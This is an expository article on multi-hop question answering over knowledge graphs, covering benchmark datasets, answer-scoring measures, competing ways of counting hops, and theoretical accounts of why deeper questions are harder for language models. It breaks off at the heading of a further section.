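# Multi-hop question answering over knowledge graphs: how the number of hops affects language model accuracy, and how hops are counted

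## Knowledge graphs, multi-hop questions and how answers are scored

Knowledge graph question answering means answering questions asked in ordinary language using a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which entities (people, films, places) are nodes and named relations are the links between them. Some questions need only one fact, while multi-hop questions need two or more facts joined together. Older systems used rules or specially trained parsers to turn the question into a formal database query. Most recent systems use large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can also answer many of these questions without a graph.

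It is not obvious whether language models do worse on questions that need more facts, or why. The answer depends partly on how researchers count the facts and mark the answers. Questions do seem likely to get harder with every fact they need, and *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) mentions work that equates a question's difficulty with its number of inference steps.

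### A small graph about *Jaws*

Take the question "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" and a graph that holds eight facts:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Jaws | director | Steven Spielberg |
| Jaws | composer | John Williams |
| Jaws | release year | 1975 |
| Jaws | starring | Roy Scheider |
| Jaws | starring | Robert Shaw |
| Jaws | starring | Richard Dreyfuss |
| Steven Spielberg | birth year | 1946 |
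| John Williams | birth year | 1932 |

Each row is a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. The question names one entity, *Jaws*, and a search through the graph has to start there, so *Jaws* is the seed entity. The relation "director" leads from it to Steven Spielberg, whom the question never names. An unnamed entity that links one step to the next is a bridge entity. From Spielberg, "birth year" leads to 1946. Each step along one triple is a hop, and the triples in order make up the answer path:

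Jaws → director → Steven Spielberg → birth year → 1946

The remaining rows can lead to many wrong answers. Stopping after one hop, at the release year, gives 1975. Following "composer" instead of "director" takes the right number of hops and gives the right kind of answer, but the result, 1932, is wrong.

Mavi and colleagues define a hop more broadly, for text as well as graphs, as one step in a chain of reasoning where each intermediate conclusion is needed to reach the next. They also call the word ambiguous, and makers of test sets do count hops differently.

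The same question can be put to the graph in SPARQL, the standard query language for graphs of this kind. With readable names in place of the codes that real graphs use, it looks like this:

```
SELECT ?year WHERE {
  :Jaws    :director   ?person .
  ?person  :birthYear  ?year .
}
```

Words with a question mark are variables. Each of the two middle lines is a triple with one or more places left open, which *CBench* (Orogat, Liu and El-Roby, 2021), a tool for comparing test sets, calls a triple pattern. The database looks for values that turn both lines into facts in the graph. The lines are joined by `?person`, which occurs in both, so the director in the first has to be the person with the birth year in the second. Given the right query and a complete graph, the database returns 1946 every time, and it would be just as reliable with five lines. The difficulty for a language model is writing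 the query, or answering without one.

### Three ways to reach the answer

A model can answer the *Jaws* question from parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights during training. It may fail because it lacks one of the facts or has it wrong. It may also fail to combine the two facts, even if it gives each correctly when asked separately.

Language models can answer many of the usual test questions from memory. El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, tested several models without access to the graph on two standard question sets, the mostly simple WebQSP and the more complicated CWQ. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, answered 76.0% of WebQSP and 54.1% of CWQ correctly. The much newer GPT-5.5 reached 79.1% and 74.0%. A correct answer from a system with a graph is therefore weak evidence that the system used it.

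The second way is to place the facts in the prompt, the text that the model receives. If the prompt contains all eight rows of the table, the model should need no knowledge of cinema. It can still overlook a triple, especially among hundreds of irrelevant ones, or fail to join the triples correctly. If the prompt leaves out a needed triple, the model again lacks a fact, and it may fill the gap from memory without any sign that it has done so.

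In most practical settings nobody knows beforehand which triples a question needs, so the system has to find them in the graph. One such system, Think-on-Graph (2023), searches hop by hop. The language model picks promising links from the seed entity, moves to the neighbouring nodes and repeats. Wisam and Li (2026) point out in *KGVoyager* that the work in such a search grows with the distance to the answer and the number of links at each node. Their own system is an agent, a language model that calls tools in a loop. It looks up the names of classes and relations, inspects how they connect, then writes, runs and revises a SPARQL query, which can span any number of hops.

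Shrestha and Kim (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, use a model only to plan which relations to follow, and an ordinary program then follows them through the graph. For a question about the genres of films by the writer of *Inception*, the plan in their simplified example is "written by" and then "has genre". The model never joins two facts itself, and it can fail only by planning the wrong relations.

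Any system that searches a graph is exposed to three kinds of failure:

- The graph may not contain the fact. El Khatib and Difallah simulate this by deleting between 20% and 80% of the triples along the answer paths. Some systems then let the language model supply the missing triple from memory, at the risk of inventing one; theirs predicts it from patterns in the rest of the graph.
- The graph may contain the triple and the search may miss it.
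- The search may bring back everything necessary and the model may still draw the wrong answer from it.

Missed triples and failed joining are both common. *Reward on Path* (2026) sorts the questions its system got at least partly wrong by where the error occurred. On WebQSP, the system failed to generate the right path in 42.4% of these cases. In the other 57.6%, it had the right path, but the model still gave a wrong or incomplete answer. On CWQ, the shares were 48.5% and 51.5%. A drop in such a system's accuracy on deeper questions therefore does not, alone, show whether searching or joining got harder.

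### Where the questions come from

Most of the test sets are based on the knowledge graphs Freebase or Wikidata. Freebase was a large general-purpose graph whose last version dates from August 2015. Volunteers run Wikidata alongside Wikipedia and still update it continuously.

WebQSP (2016) uses Freebase and takes its questions from WebQuestions, an older collection of real questions gathered from Google's search box suggestions. Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, recruited five annotators who knew Freebase well. For each question, an annotator picked the seed entity, the relation that leads to the answer, and then any further conditions. Software assembled the SPARQL query from these choices. This worked for 4,737 of the 5,810 questions. People mostly type simple things into a search box, though, and *A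 Survey on Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Base* (2020) puts the share of simple questions in WebQuestions at 84%.

*The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* (Talmor and Berant, 2018) introduced ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), which also uses Freebase and was meant to be harder. Talmor and Berant wrote a program that extended WebQSP queries and turned them into stilted English, which crowd workers then reworded, producing 34,689 questions. In 45% of them, a description replaces a named entity, which adds a bridge, as in "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" Another 45% add a condition, as in "Which Robert Pattinson film was produced by Erwin Stoff?" This question has two seed entities, and no single path covers it. Two branches meet at the answer, and the full set of triples is called the answer subgraph. The remaining 10% use superlatives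 or comparisons. Talmor and Berant concede that having a program choose what to ask is artificial.

MetaQA (2017) is even more artificial, and more convenient for studying hops. *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) took one-hop questions about films from an earlier set, WikiMovies, and used its film graph to add 21 types of two-hop question and 15 types of three-hop question by filling names into text templates. "Who co-starred with Joel Evans?" takes two hops, from actor to film to actor. "Who directed films that share actors with the film Last Passenger?" takes three. The collection has over 400,000 questions, sorted by hop count. Its graph is small, with 43,234 entities, 134,741 triples and only nine relations according to Shrestha and Kim, so a model that plans a path has few relations to choose from at each hop.

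LC-QuAD 2.0 (2019) has 30,000 questions that work on both Wikidata and DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia. Dubey, Banerjee and colleagues generated queries from 22 templates, then crowd workers put them into proper English, reworded them and checked that the meaning hadn't changed. QALD-10 (2022) is much smaller, with 394 test questions over Wikidata. Usbeck, Yan and colleagues collected the questions from fluent English speakers, and computer scientists wrote the queries by hand. One of the questions closely resembles the *Jaws* example: "In which year was the author of 'The Vanishing Half' born?"

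Researchers score a model's responses against the reference answers that come with a test set, but *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found many of those reference answers faulty.

### Marking the answers

The earlier question about *Jaws* has one right answer, but many questions, including most in MetaQA, have several. "Who starred in *Jaws*?" has three right answers, called gold answers, in the small graph: Roy Scheider, Robert Shaw and Richard Dreyfuss. Suppose a model returns four names in this order: Steven Spielberg, Robert Shaw, Roy Scheider, John Williams.

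Exact match gives a point only for complete agreement. When there are several answers, the strict version compares the whole predicted set with the whole gold set, and the example scores 0. When there is one answer, exact match often compares two pieces of text, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. In their audit, Zhang and colleagues cite the WebQSP question of what the Australian dollar is called. The gold answer is "AUD", so "Australian dollar" counts as wrong.

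Hit is much less strict. One correct answer anywhere in the output is enough, so the example scores 1. Hits@1 depends only on the first answer. In the example, that is Spielberg, who directed the film, so the score is 0.

F1 combines two fractions. Write A for the set of predicted answers and G for the set of gold answers:

- precision = |A ∩ G| / |A|, the share of the predictions that are correct, here 2/4
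- recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the gold answers that the model found, here 2/3
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 4/7, or about 0.57

The usual practice, as in *Memory-augmented Query Reconstruction for LLM-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025), is to compute F1 for each question and average the scores, which gives macro F1.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends on the position of the first correct answer in the list. Here that answer is Shaw, in second place, so the reciprocal rank is 1/2. MRR is the average of the reciprocal ranks over all questions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) lists MRR among the measures for search results.

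The table sets the example beside three other outputs:

| Output, in order | Exact match | Hit | Hits@1 | F1 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg, Shaw, Scheider, Williams | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Shaw, Scheider, Spielberg, Williams | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Shaw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Scheider, Shaw, Dreyfuss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model that names only Shaw gets the same full marks on Hit, Hits@1 and reciprocal rank as a model that names all three actors. Scores for real systems also depend on the measure. The best system in the WebQSP paper by Yih and colleagues had an average F1 of 71.7% but gave a complete answer set for only 63.9% of the questions. *Reasoning of Large Language Models over Knowledge Graphs with Super-Relations* (2025) reports mainly Hits@1 because some of its test sets have one answer per question. It notes, however, that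 Think-on-Graph, a weaker system in its comparison, can return a more complete set of answers.

The names of the measures can also mislead. *LLM-based Discriminative Reasoning for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2024) warns that Hits@1 is commonly miscalculated. If the answer is "apple" and a model says "pear, apple, banana", Hits@1 is 0, but some evaluations record a 1. *Ontology-Guided Reverse Thinking Makes Large Language Models Stronger* (2025) builds this into its definition and gives a full point for "Christianity, Hinduism, Islam" where the gold answer is Hinduism, so its measure is actually Hit. El Khatib and Difallah use "exact match accuracy" for a score that accepts any one of the gold answers. Some systems return an unordered set, which has no first answer. *Domain Specific Question Answering Over Knowledge Graphs* (2023) picks one member at random and treats it as the top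 prediction.

F1 also has more than one version. Micro F1 pools the answers to all questions before computing precision and recall, so questions with long answer lists count more. Orogat and colleagues compared two older systems, gAnswer and WDAqua, on successive QALD test sets. gAnswer scored higher on a measure that credits a question for any overlap with the gold answers, while WDAqua scored higher on micro F1.

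Answer lists tend to grow with the number of hops. A film has several actors, each actor has many films, and each of those films has its own writers. Finding all the correct answers then becomes much harder than finding one. Shrestha and Kim tested a small neural search program on MetaQA. On one-hop questions, it found at least one correct answer 99.6% of the time and recovered 96.8% of all the gold answers. On three-hop questions, it found at least one 91.1% of the time but recovered only 44.6% of the gold answers.

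Whether accuracy falls much as the number of hops increases can depend on the measure. In the same experiments, GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered from memory and could list up to 50 names per question. Its Hit score fell from 56.0% on one-hop questions to 24.7% on two-hop and 20.9% on three-hop questions, while its micro F1 was 28.2%, 28.5% and 24.7% respectively. Micro F1 fell less partly because the model's precision was low on one-hop questions, the easiest ones, where fewer than a fifth of the names it listed were correct.

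## Four ways to count the hops in a question

The *Jaws* question takes two hops by any reasonable count. Its query has two relations, its answer path has two triples, and the small graph has no shorter path from the film to 1946. For other questions these numbers differ, so a question can count as one-hop in one paper and three-hop in another. Researchers count hops in one of four ways: from the template behind the question, the shortest path in the graph from the seed entity to the answer, the relations in the SPARQL query, or an answer subgraph they have checked.

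### The template label

MetaQA's hop counts come from its templates. Zhang and colleagues, who made the dataset, chose a sequence of entity types, then wrote English wordings for it. Of the 21 two-hop question types, 18 go from a person to that person's films and then to another person, a year, a language or a genre. The other three go from a film to a person and then to other films. For the three-hop questions, Zhang and colleagues left out sequences that sound confusing in English, such as "The directors of the movies acted by X have directed which movies?"

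A template label requires no computation, and everyone who uses MetaQA gets the same label for each question. But only generated questions have template labels, so this method can't count the hops in questions people type into a search box.

The label also describes the route in the template, which can be longer than the distance to the answer. The question "Who directed films that share actors with *Jaws*?" is labeled three hops because its template goes from film to actor to film to director. Spielberg is a correct answer because Richard Dreyfuss starred in both *Jaws* and *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, which Spielberg directed. But Spielberg also directed *Jaws*, so he is only one hop from it. George Lucas, who directed Dreyfuss in *American Graffiti*, is also correct and is three hops away. *UniKGQA* (2022) describes MetaQA's hop counts as the distance from seed entity to answer,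 which is incorrect for Spielberg.

Templates can also produce wrong answers. Gao, Fodor and Kifer (2019), in *Querying Knowledge via Multi-Hop English Questions*, found that MetaQA's makers had overlooked films with identical titles. The graph has three films called *Jane Eyre*, so a question about co-stars can return people who appeared in different versions. By their count, 21.4% of the two-hop test questions and 56.5% of the three-hop ones have wrong reference answers, more than half of them because of shared titles. They checked about half of the remaining cases by hand and found MetaQA wrong in all of them. A system that follows every hop correctly can therefore be marked wrong, and this will happen more often at three hops than at two.

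### The shortest path from seed entity to answer

Most test sets have no templates, but they do have answers. A program can search outwards from the seed entity until it reaches the answer, then count the triples on the path. This works for any question with a known seed entity and answer, and nobody has to interpret the question. However, the path may have nothing to do with the question.

Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, give the example "What is the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild?" The reasoning takes three hops in Wikidata:

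Gregory the Illuminator → child → St. Vrtanes I → child → St. Husik I → canonization status → saint

Gregory is a saint too, so Wikidata also contains this path:

Gregory the Illuminator → canonization status → saint

The shortest path is one hop, but it answers a question about Gregory himself. It ends at the right node only because grandfather and grandson have the same status. If the grandson had only been beatified, the same reasoning would give a wrong answer.

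Cattaneo and colleagues define a shortcut as a shortest path with fewer hops than the path stated in the question. Some shortcuts are harmless. In "Which country is home to the administrative region that includes Nieuw-Weerdinge?", the stated path has two hops, from the village to the municipality of Emmen and from there to the Netherlands. Wikidata also links Nieuw-Weerdinge directly to the Netherlands, and this one-hop path is sound because a village lies in the same country as its municipality. The shortest path for Gregory also has one hop but is wrong, and only someone who reads the relations can tell the two cases apart.

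Another problem is that the number of equally short paths between two nodes grows roughly exponentially with the distance, and at most one of them is the path that the question describes. Most of the others carry different information, though a few carry the same information because Wikidata often stores a fact in both directions, as "child" and as "father".

Cattaneo and colleagues measured the damage on GTSQA, their set of Wikidata questions with a verified answer subgraph for each. They collected all triples on the shortest paths between seed entities and answers and compared them with the triples that the questions need. The figures are averages per question:

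| Hops in the verified subgraph | Triples needed | Triples on shortest paths | Needed triples that lie on a shortest path | Shortest-path triples that the question needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.37 | 2.67 | 100.0% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 3.08 | 19.6 | 89.8% | 52.7% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 46.3 | 54.7% | 29.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 100.4 | 27.5% | 13.3% |

At four hops, only 13% of the shortest-path triples belong to the answer subgraph, and over 72% of the needed triples are not on any shortest path. The four-hop row covers just 50 questions, all with a single seed entity, but the decline is steady from row to row.

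When Cattaneo and colleagues put all the shortest-path triples in the prompt of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, its accuracy dropped sharply as the number of hops rose. They had kept only questions that the model could answer from the verified subgraph, so the likely causes are the triples missing from the prompt and the many irrelevant ones in it.

Shortest paths are nevertheless widely used for training, and probably also for counting hops. *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023) trains its model on them and lists 40.91% of CWQ questions as one-hop. That share is surprisingly high, given that each CWQ question was built by adding something to a simpler one, but it makes sense if the hop count is the length of the shortest path. *SkewRoute* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same split to one decimal place, but defines a hop as one piece of knowledge critical for reasoning, which should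 produce far fewer one-hop questions.

### The number of relations in the query

If a test set supplies a SPARQL query for each question, the relations in the query can serve as the hop count. The query for Gregory's grandchild would look like this, again with readable names:

```
SELECT ?status WHERE {
  :Gregory     :child               ?child .
  ?child       :child               ?grandchild .
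  ?grandchild  :canonizationStatus  ?status .
}
```

The count is three, and Gregory's own sainthood does not affect it, which is an advantage over the shortest path. However, the count depends on how the query is written. A line stating that the answer must be a building adds one relation, and another author might leave it out. A question can also get a new query in a later edition of a dataset. QALD-9, an earlier edition of QALD-10, took 402 of its 408 questions from previous editions, and Orogat and colleagues found that 231 of those had the same wording but a new query.

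Some hop counts are too high. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, uses the number of relations as the hop count and gets four for "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?", although most readers would look for only one fact, the place of burial.

A query can even have several relations but no path from the entity in the question to the answer. One QALD-9 question is "Which building after the Burj Khalifa has the most floors?" Its query looks up the number of floors in the Burj Khalifa, finds all buildings, looks up their floors, and keeps the building with the most floors among those with fewer than the Burj Khalifa. The query has three relations, but it links the Burj Khalifa to the answer only by comparing two numbers, so no sequence of triples leads from one to the other.

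Canedo was aware of the problem and grouped the 43 QALD questions with three or more hops, by his count, according to their query structure. Only 11 were chains. In the patterns below, P1, P2 and P3 stand for any relation. The example questions are not from QALD. The chain and fan-out examples come from GTSQA, and the fan-out example is slightly reworded.

| Shape | Queries | Pattern | Example question |
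|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential chain | 11 | `?a P1 ?b . ?b P2 ?c` | Where is Ruprecht V of Nassau's mother-in-law buried? |
| Transitive closure | 17 | `?x P1/P279* ?y` | Which museums are in Amsterdam? |
| Fan-out | 10 | `?x P1 ?a . ?x P2 ?b . ?x P3 ?c` | Who was at the 2002 World Cup and played for Dinamo Zagreb and Sevilla? |
| Mixed | 5 | `?x P1 ?a . ?x P2 ?b . FILTER()` | Which films by directors born in Cincinnati came out before 1980? |

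In a sequential chain, each step needs the result of the one before. To find the grave of Ruprecht's mother-in-law, a system has to find his wife, then her mother, then the place of burial, so the three relations count as three hops.

A transitive closure follows the same relation as many times as necessary. In P279*, P279 is Wikidata's code for "subclass of", and the asterisk means zero or more repetitions. If Wikidata lists a building in Amsterdam as a museum, one triple is enough to show that it is a museum, but if it is listed as an art museum, a second triple is needed to show that art museums are a kind of museum. Answers to the same query can therefore require different numbers of hops, and counting the relations in the query's text doesn't show how many each answer needs. Queries with a transitive closure were the largest group, with 17 of the 43.

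In a fan-out, three or more relations attach to the same node. The footballer in the example has to meet three conditions, but he is only one hop from the World Cup and from each club. A system can check the conditions in any order, because none depends on the result of another.

The mixed queries combine relations with a filter, a test that the values found must pass. Answering the example requires finding the films' directors, the directors' birthplaces and the films' release years, then comparing each year with 1980. *Jaws* qualifies, since Spielberg was born in Cincinnati. The comparison is also a reasoning step, but it isn't counted as a hop.

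The count of 11 chains may be too high, because Canedo's program checks for a transitive closure, then a fan-out, then a filter, and labels every remaining question a chain. It would label "Which films by directors born in Cincinnati starred Roy Scheider?" a chain, although the question's two conditions branch off from the film. However, some of the 17 transitive closures may also contain a long chain. The classification does show that, at least in this sample, a count of three or more relations is usually a poor guide to how many steps have to follow one another.

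A count of relations combines depth and width. Depth is the longest run of triples from a seed entity to the answer, and width is the number of branches that meet on the way. The question about Ruprecht is three deep and one wide, while the question about the footballer is one deep and three wide. Both questions have a count of three. If accuracy falls as this number rises, the cause could be longer chains, more conditions, or both. Width alone can make a question hard. The systems that Cattaneo and colleagues tested did badly on questions with three or more seed entities even when the answer was one hop away.

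Wide queries are common enough to affect results. Orogat and colleagues record a query's size separately from its shape. In the first version of LC-QuAD, no query has more than three triple patterns, and 27% are stars, which have exactly one node with more than two neighbours. Across QALD-1 to QALD-9, stars make up about 15% of the queries without filters or optional parts.

### The depth of a verified answer subgraph

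The most informative count starts from the full set of triples that a question needs. In GTSQA, a language model proposes the question, its triples and a SPARQL query. A program then runs the query on the graph to confirm that it returns the proposed answer and uses the proposed triples. The hop count is the greatest distance between a seed entity and the answer, following only those triples. The question about the footballer has one hop, and the question about Gregory's grandchild has three, because the direct link from Gregory to "saint" is not among the triples that the question needs.

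Cattaneo and colleagues also give each question a code for its shape, in which each bracketed number is the length of a branch. A three-hop chain is (3), and a question with three seed entities, each one hop from the answer, is (1)(1)(1). The code shows depth and width separately. Of the 1,622 test questions, 521 are one hop deep, and 371 of those have two to four seed entities. That is why one-hop questions in the table above need 2.37 triples on average.

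A question can name more entities than are needed to answer it, so its hop count can be higher than the number of hops required. One example is "Which musical instrument is played by both Yehonatan Geffen's child and Francis Lickerish?" The branch from Geffen is two hops long, from him to his child Aviv and then to the guitar. The branch from Lickerish is one hop, so the shape is (2)(1) and the depth is two. But Wikidata lists only one instrument for Lickerish, the guitar, so a system that ignores Geffen gets the right answer in one hop. To find such cases, Cattaneo and colleagues reran the queries with every possible subset of the seed entities. About 26% of the training questions had at least one unnecessary seed entity. They excluded such questions from the test set.

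This check removes seed entities, but it doesn't look for other relations that would give the same answer. The question about Nieuw-Weerdinge therefore still counts as two hops, although one sound hop is enough. Verification shows that a set of triples leads to the answer, but a model may have an easier way to reach it. A program also can't confirm that the English question means the same as the query. Cattaneo and colleagues asked people to judge this for a sample of 150 questions, and both annotators found at least a near match for 92% of them.

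Counting hops from a verified subgraph takes more work than the other methods, and the older test sets don't include such subgraphs. The definition also suits only some questions. GTSQA leaves out questions that involve counting, comparisons or negation, so it would exclude one like the Burj Khalifa question.

The table applies three of the four counts to the examples. It omits template labels because none of these questions comes from MetaQA. If a question has more than one seed entity, the shortest path starts from the one nearest the answer.

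| Question about | Shortest path | Relations in the query | Depth of the subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| the birth year of the director of *Jaws* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gregory's grandchild | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| the country of Nieuw-Weerdinge's region | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| the footballer | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| the instrument | 1 | 3 | 2 |

### What to state with a hop count

A paper that reports accuracy by number of hops should name its counting rule and make clear whether its authors computed the counts or copied them from earlier work. Some further details can change the numbers:

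- **The graph, its version and any trimming.** In MetaQA's graph, one triple links a film to an actor. Freebase puts an unnamed node for the role between them, so the same link takes two. Researchers also cut large graphs down to make searches affordable. *Reasoning on Graphs* did this with Freebase, and many later papers reuse its smaller graphs. According to Cattaneo and colleagues, these reach only two hops from the seed entities, although some CWQ questions need four.
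- **The choice of seed entity and answer when there are several.** For the question about films that share actors with *Jaws*, the distance is one hop to Spielberg and three to Lucas. A paper could report the nearest answer, the farthest or an average.
- **Width.** The number of seed entities and the total number of triples belong next to the depth. Without them, nobody can tell a long chain from a list of conditions.
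- **Special parts of queries.** Authors have to decide whether a line that only gives the type of an entity counts as a hop, how to count a relation that can repeat, and what to do with filters. They should also say how many questions got no count at all.
- **Shortcuts and spare conditions.** If the authors can compute both the intended path and the shortest one, they can report how often the shortest is shorter. A sample read by hand would show how many of those cases resemble Gregory's grandchild and how many resemble Nieuw-Weerdinge.
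- **The number of questions at each hop count.** Deep questions are usually scarce. Canedo had 12 at four hops, so a single question moves the average for that group by up to eight percentage points.

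## Theoretical reasons why more hops should be harder

Researchers give three reasons why accuracy should fall as questions require more hops. Each extra hop adds another chance of a mistake. It also multiplies the paths a search has to consider. Finally, it adds a step to a computation that a language model may have to finish in a fixed number of layers. These reasons predict different patterns, so experiments can help distinguish them.

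### Compounding error

Suppose that a model gets each hop right with probability p, that a mistake at one hop doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another, and that the answer is right only if every hop is right. The accuracy on a question with k hops is then p multiplied by itself k times, or p^k:

| Chance of getting each hop right | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
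| 0.95 | 95.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% | 81.5% |
| 0.80 | 80.0% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 41.0% |

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves this formula for any chain of reasoning steps that meets the same conditions. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces a well-known version to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who applied it in 2023 to every token (a word or part of a word) that a model writes. The 2025 paper argues that tokens don't all carry the same risk of error, and hops probably don't either.

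The formula can be tested by dividing the accuracy at each hop count by the accuracy at the previous one. The ratio should be constant and equal to the one-hop accuracy, even though the loss in percentage points shrinks with each hop. For example, 64.0/80.0 and 51.2/64.0 are both 0.8. If the ratio is constant but lower than the one-hop accuracy, the model may be failing to join facts as well as failing to recall them, because a k-hop question needs k facts and k − 1 joins. With a 0.95 chance of recalling each fact and a 0.9 chance of making each join, accuracy for one to four hops is 95.0%, 81.2%, 69.4% and 59.4%, and the ratio is always 0.855.

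In practice, mistakes on different hops are rarely independent. Suppose a model gets every hop right on famous films but only 60% of hops right on obscure ones, and half the questions are of each kind. One-hop accuracy is 80%. Four-hop accuracy is 56%, compared with 41% if mistakes were independent, and the ratio of accuracy to accuracy with one fewer hop rises from 0.85 at two hops to 0.93 at four. If we know only that the model gets 80% of hops right on average, four-hop accuracy can be anywhere from 20%, if the mistakes all fall on different questions, to 80%, if they fall on the same ones.

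An early mistake can also cause later ones. But if every hop has to be right, the first mistake already makes the answer wrong. The later mistakes therefore don't make accuracy fall faster than p^k, contrary to what *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) concludes. Accuracy falls faster than p^k only if later hops are harder even when all the earlier ones were right, perhaps because longer questions are harder to understand.

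Other departures raise accuracy. A model can follow the wrong relation and still reach the right answer, as with Gregory the Illuminator's sainthood, and an agent that checks its results can correct a mistake.

Inferring compounding from a drop alone is therefore risky. Shrestha and Kim suggest that compounding explains why Qwen3-30B, one of the models they used to plan relations, did badly on three-hop questions. But its Hit scores were 96.2%, 98.8% and 49.5% on one-, two- and three-hop questions, and no constant ratio produces a slight gain at the second hop and a loss of half at the third.

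The formula applies to steps that run in parallel as well as steps that follow one another. *Faith and Fate* (2023), an early study of how transformers combine steps, derives that errors accumulate in both cases. A question with three separate conditions should then be about as hard as a three-hop chain.

### The growth of the search

A system that searches a graph has to find the answer path among many others. If every entity has b links, there are b paths of one hop from the starting entity, b² of two hops and b^k of k hops.

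In MetaQA's film graph, an entity has about 6.2 links on average (twice the number of triples divided by the number of entities). That gives roughly 6 paths of one hop, 39 of two, 242 of three and 1,500 of four. The real numbers can be much higher because some entities have far more links than others. For example, a path that passes through a popular genre can continue to every film in that genre.

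Knowing which relations to follow makes the search much smaller. Six links leave *Jaws* in the small example graph, but only one is "director". The number of paths is then found by multiplying the number of links of the right type at each hop. If a film has three actors, each actor made 40 films, and each film has one director, the question "Who directed films that share actors with this film?" has 3 × 40 × 1 = 120 paths. "Where was her mother's mother's mother born?" takes four hops but has only one path, because everyone has one biological mother and one birthplace. "Which films are dramas?" takes one hop and can have thousands of answers.

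The system still has to choose the relations. MetaQA's graph has nine relations, which allow 729 sequences of three even ignoring the direction of travel, but the test set has only 15 types of three-hop question. In Shrestha and Kim's experiment, GPT-5-mini planned the relations, and the program that followed them visited an average of only 21 nodes per three-hop question.

Systems without such a plan usually keep only the most promising links. Shrestha and Kim's small neural search program keeps the best three or five relations at each hop and about 30 entities for each. This keeps the search manageable, but the program never returns to a link it has discarded, so errors compound from hop to hop.

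If search is the main difficulty, accuracy should depend more on the number of candidate paths than on the number of hops. Questions with many hops should stay easy when each hop has only one value, and even questions with few hops should be hard if they pass through nodes with many edges.

### What a model can compute in one pass

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one new token. A model that answers immediately must make all the hops within a single forward pass.

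Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a limit on one-layer transformers. Their task is function composition, applying one function to the result of another. The prompt gives n people's mothers ("the mother of John is Helen"), then n people's professions ("Helen is a doctor"), and the model must name the profession of John's mother.

The proof imagines three people. Grace knows all the mothers, Faye knows all the professions, and Xavier has to answer. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace only has to send "Helen". Faye doesn't know that Helen is the one who matters, so she has to send the whole list of professions, which takes n log₂ n bits. One layer of attention faces the same problem, because the token that asks about John can't look for Helen until it has found her name. If the layer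 has H heads that each pass on d + 1 numbers of q bits, it can't answer every such question when

H(d + 1)q < n log₂ n

For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, a reasonable size for a small modern model, the left side is 66,048 bits. The theorem therefore applies only when each list has more than about 5,300 entries, and even then the error rate it guarantees never exceeds one third. The theorem also isn't specific to the second hop. Peng and colleagues note that the same reasoning covers a list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. They also write that their results on composition "break down for multiple layers", and current models have dozens of layers.

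Transformers with more layers can follow much longer chains. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied jumps through a string of letters such as `baebcabebdea`. Each hop goes back to the previous occurrence of the current letter and takes the letter that follows it. The string ends in *a*, and the previous *a* is followed by *b*, which is the one-hop answer. The *b* before that one is followed by *c*, the two-hop answer. They proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops. Three layers are therefore enough for two or three hops, four for four hops, and six for sixteen. Once every position has found its one-hop jump, the next layer can join two of these into a two-hop jump, and the layer after that can join two two-hop jumps into a four-hop jump.

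Small models trained on the task followed the same pattern, with each extra layer roughly doubling the number of hops a model could learn. The proof that fewer layers are not enough relies on an unproven conjecture about parallel computers and covers only hop counts that grow with the length of the text. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) shows that a model can sometimes handle more hops than this doubling would allow if the facts appear in a favourable order.

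Doubling doesn't work for every task. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) introduces a task that lists the functions in reverse order and needs another piece of the question at nearly every step. Because the question comes last, the model can't compute the jumps in advance at earlier tokens. The paper proves, without relying on any conjecture, that a Transformer with L layers can't solve the L-step task whenever Hdq ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt. One more layer is enough to solve it. But for a two-layer model of the size above, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 2^4096 tokens, far longer than any real prompt.

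*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) examines what a fixed number of layers can do. By its formula, 32 layers are enough to tell whether any path connects two nodes in a graph of up to 64 nodes, however many hops the path takes. For 80 layers, the limit is about a billion nodes. The construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for a graph of n nodes, so the billion-node limit can't be reached in practice.

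### Facts in memory and the cost of learning

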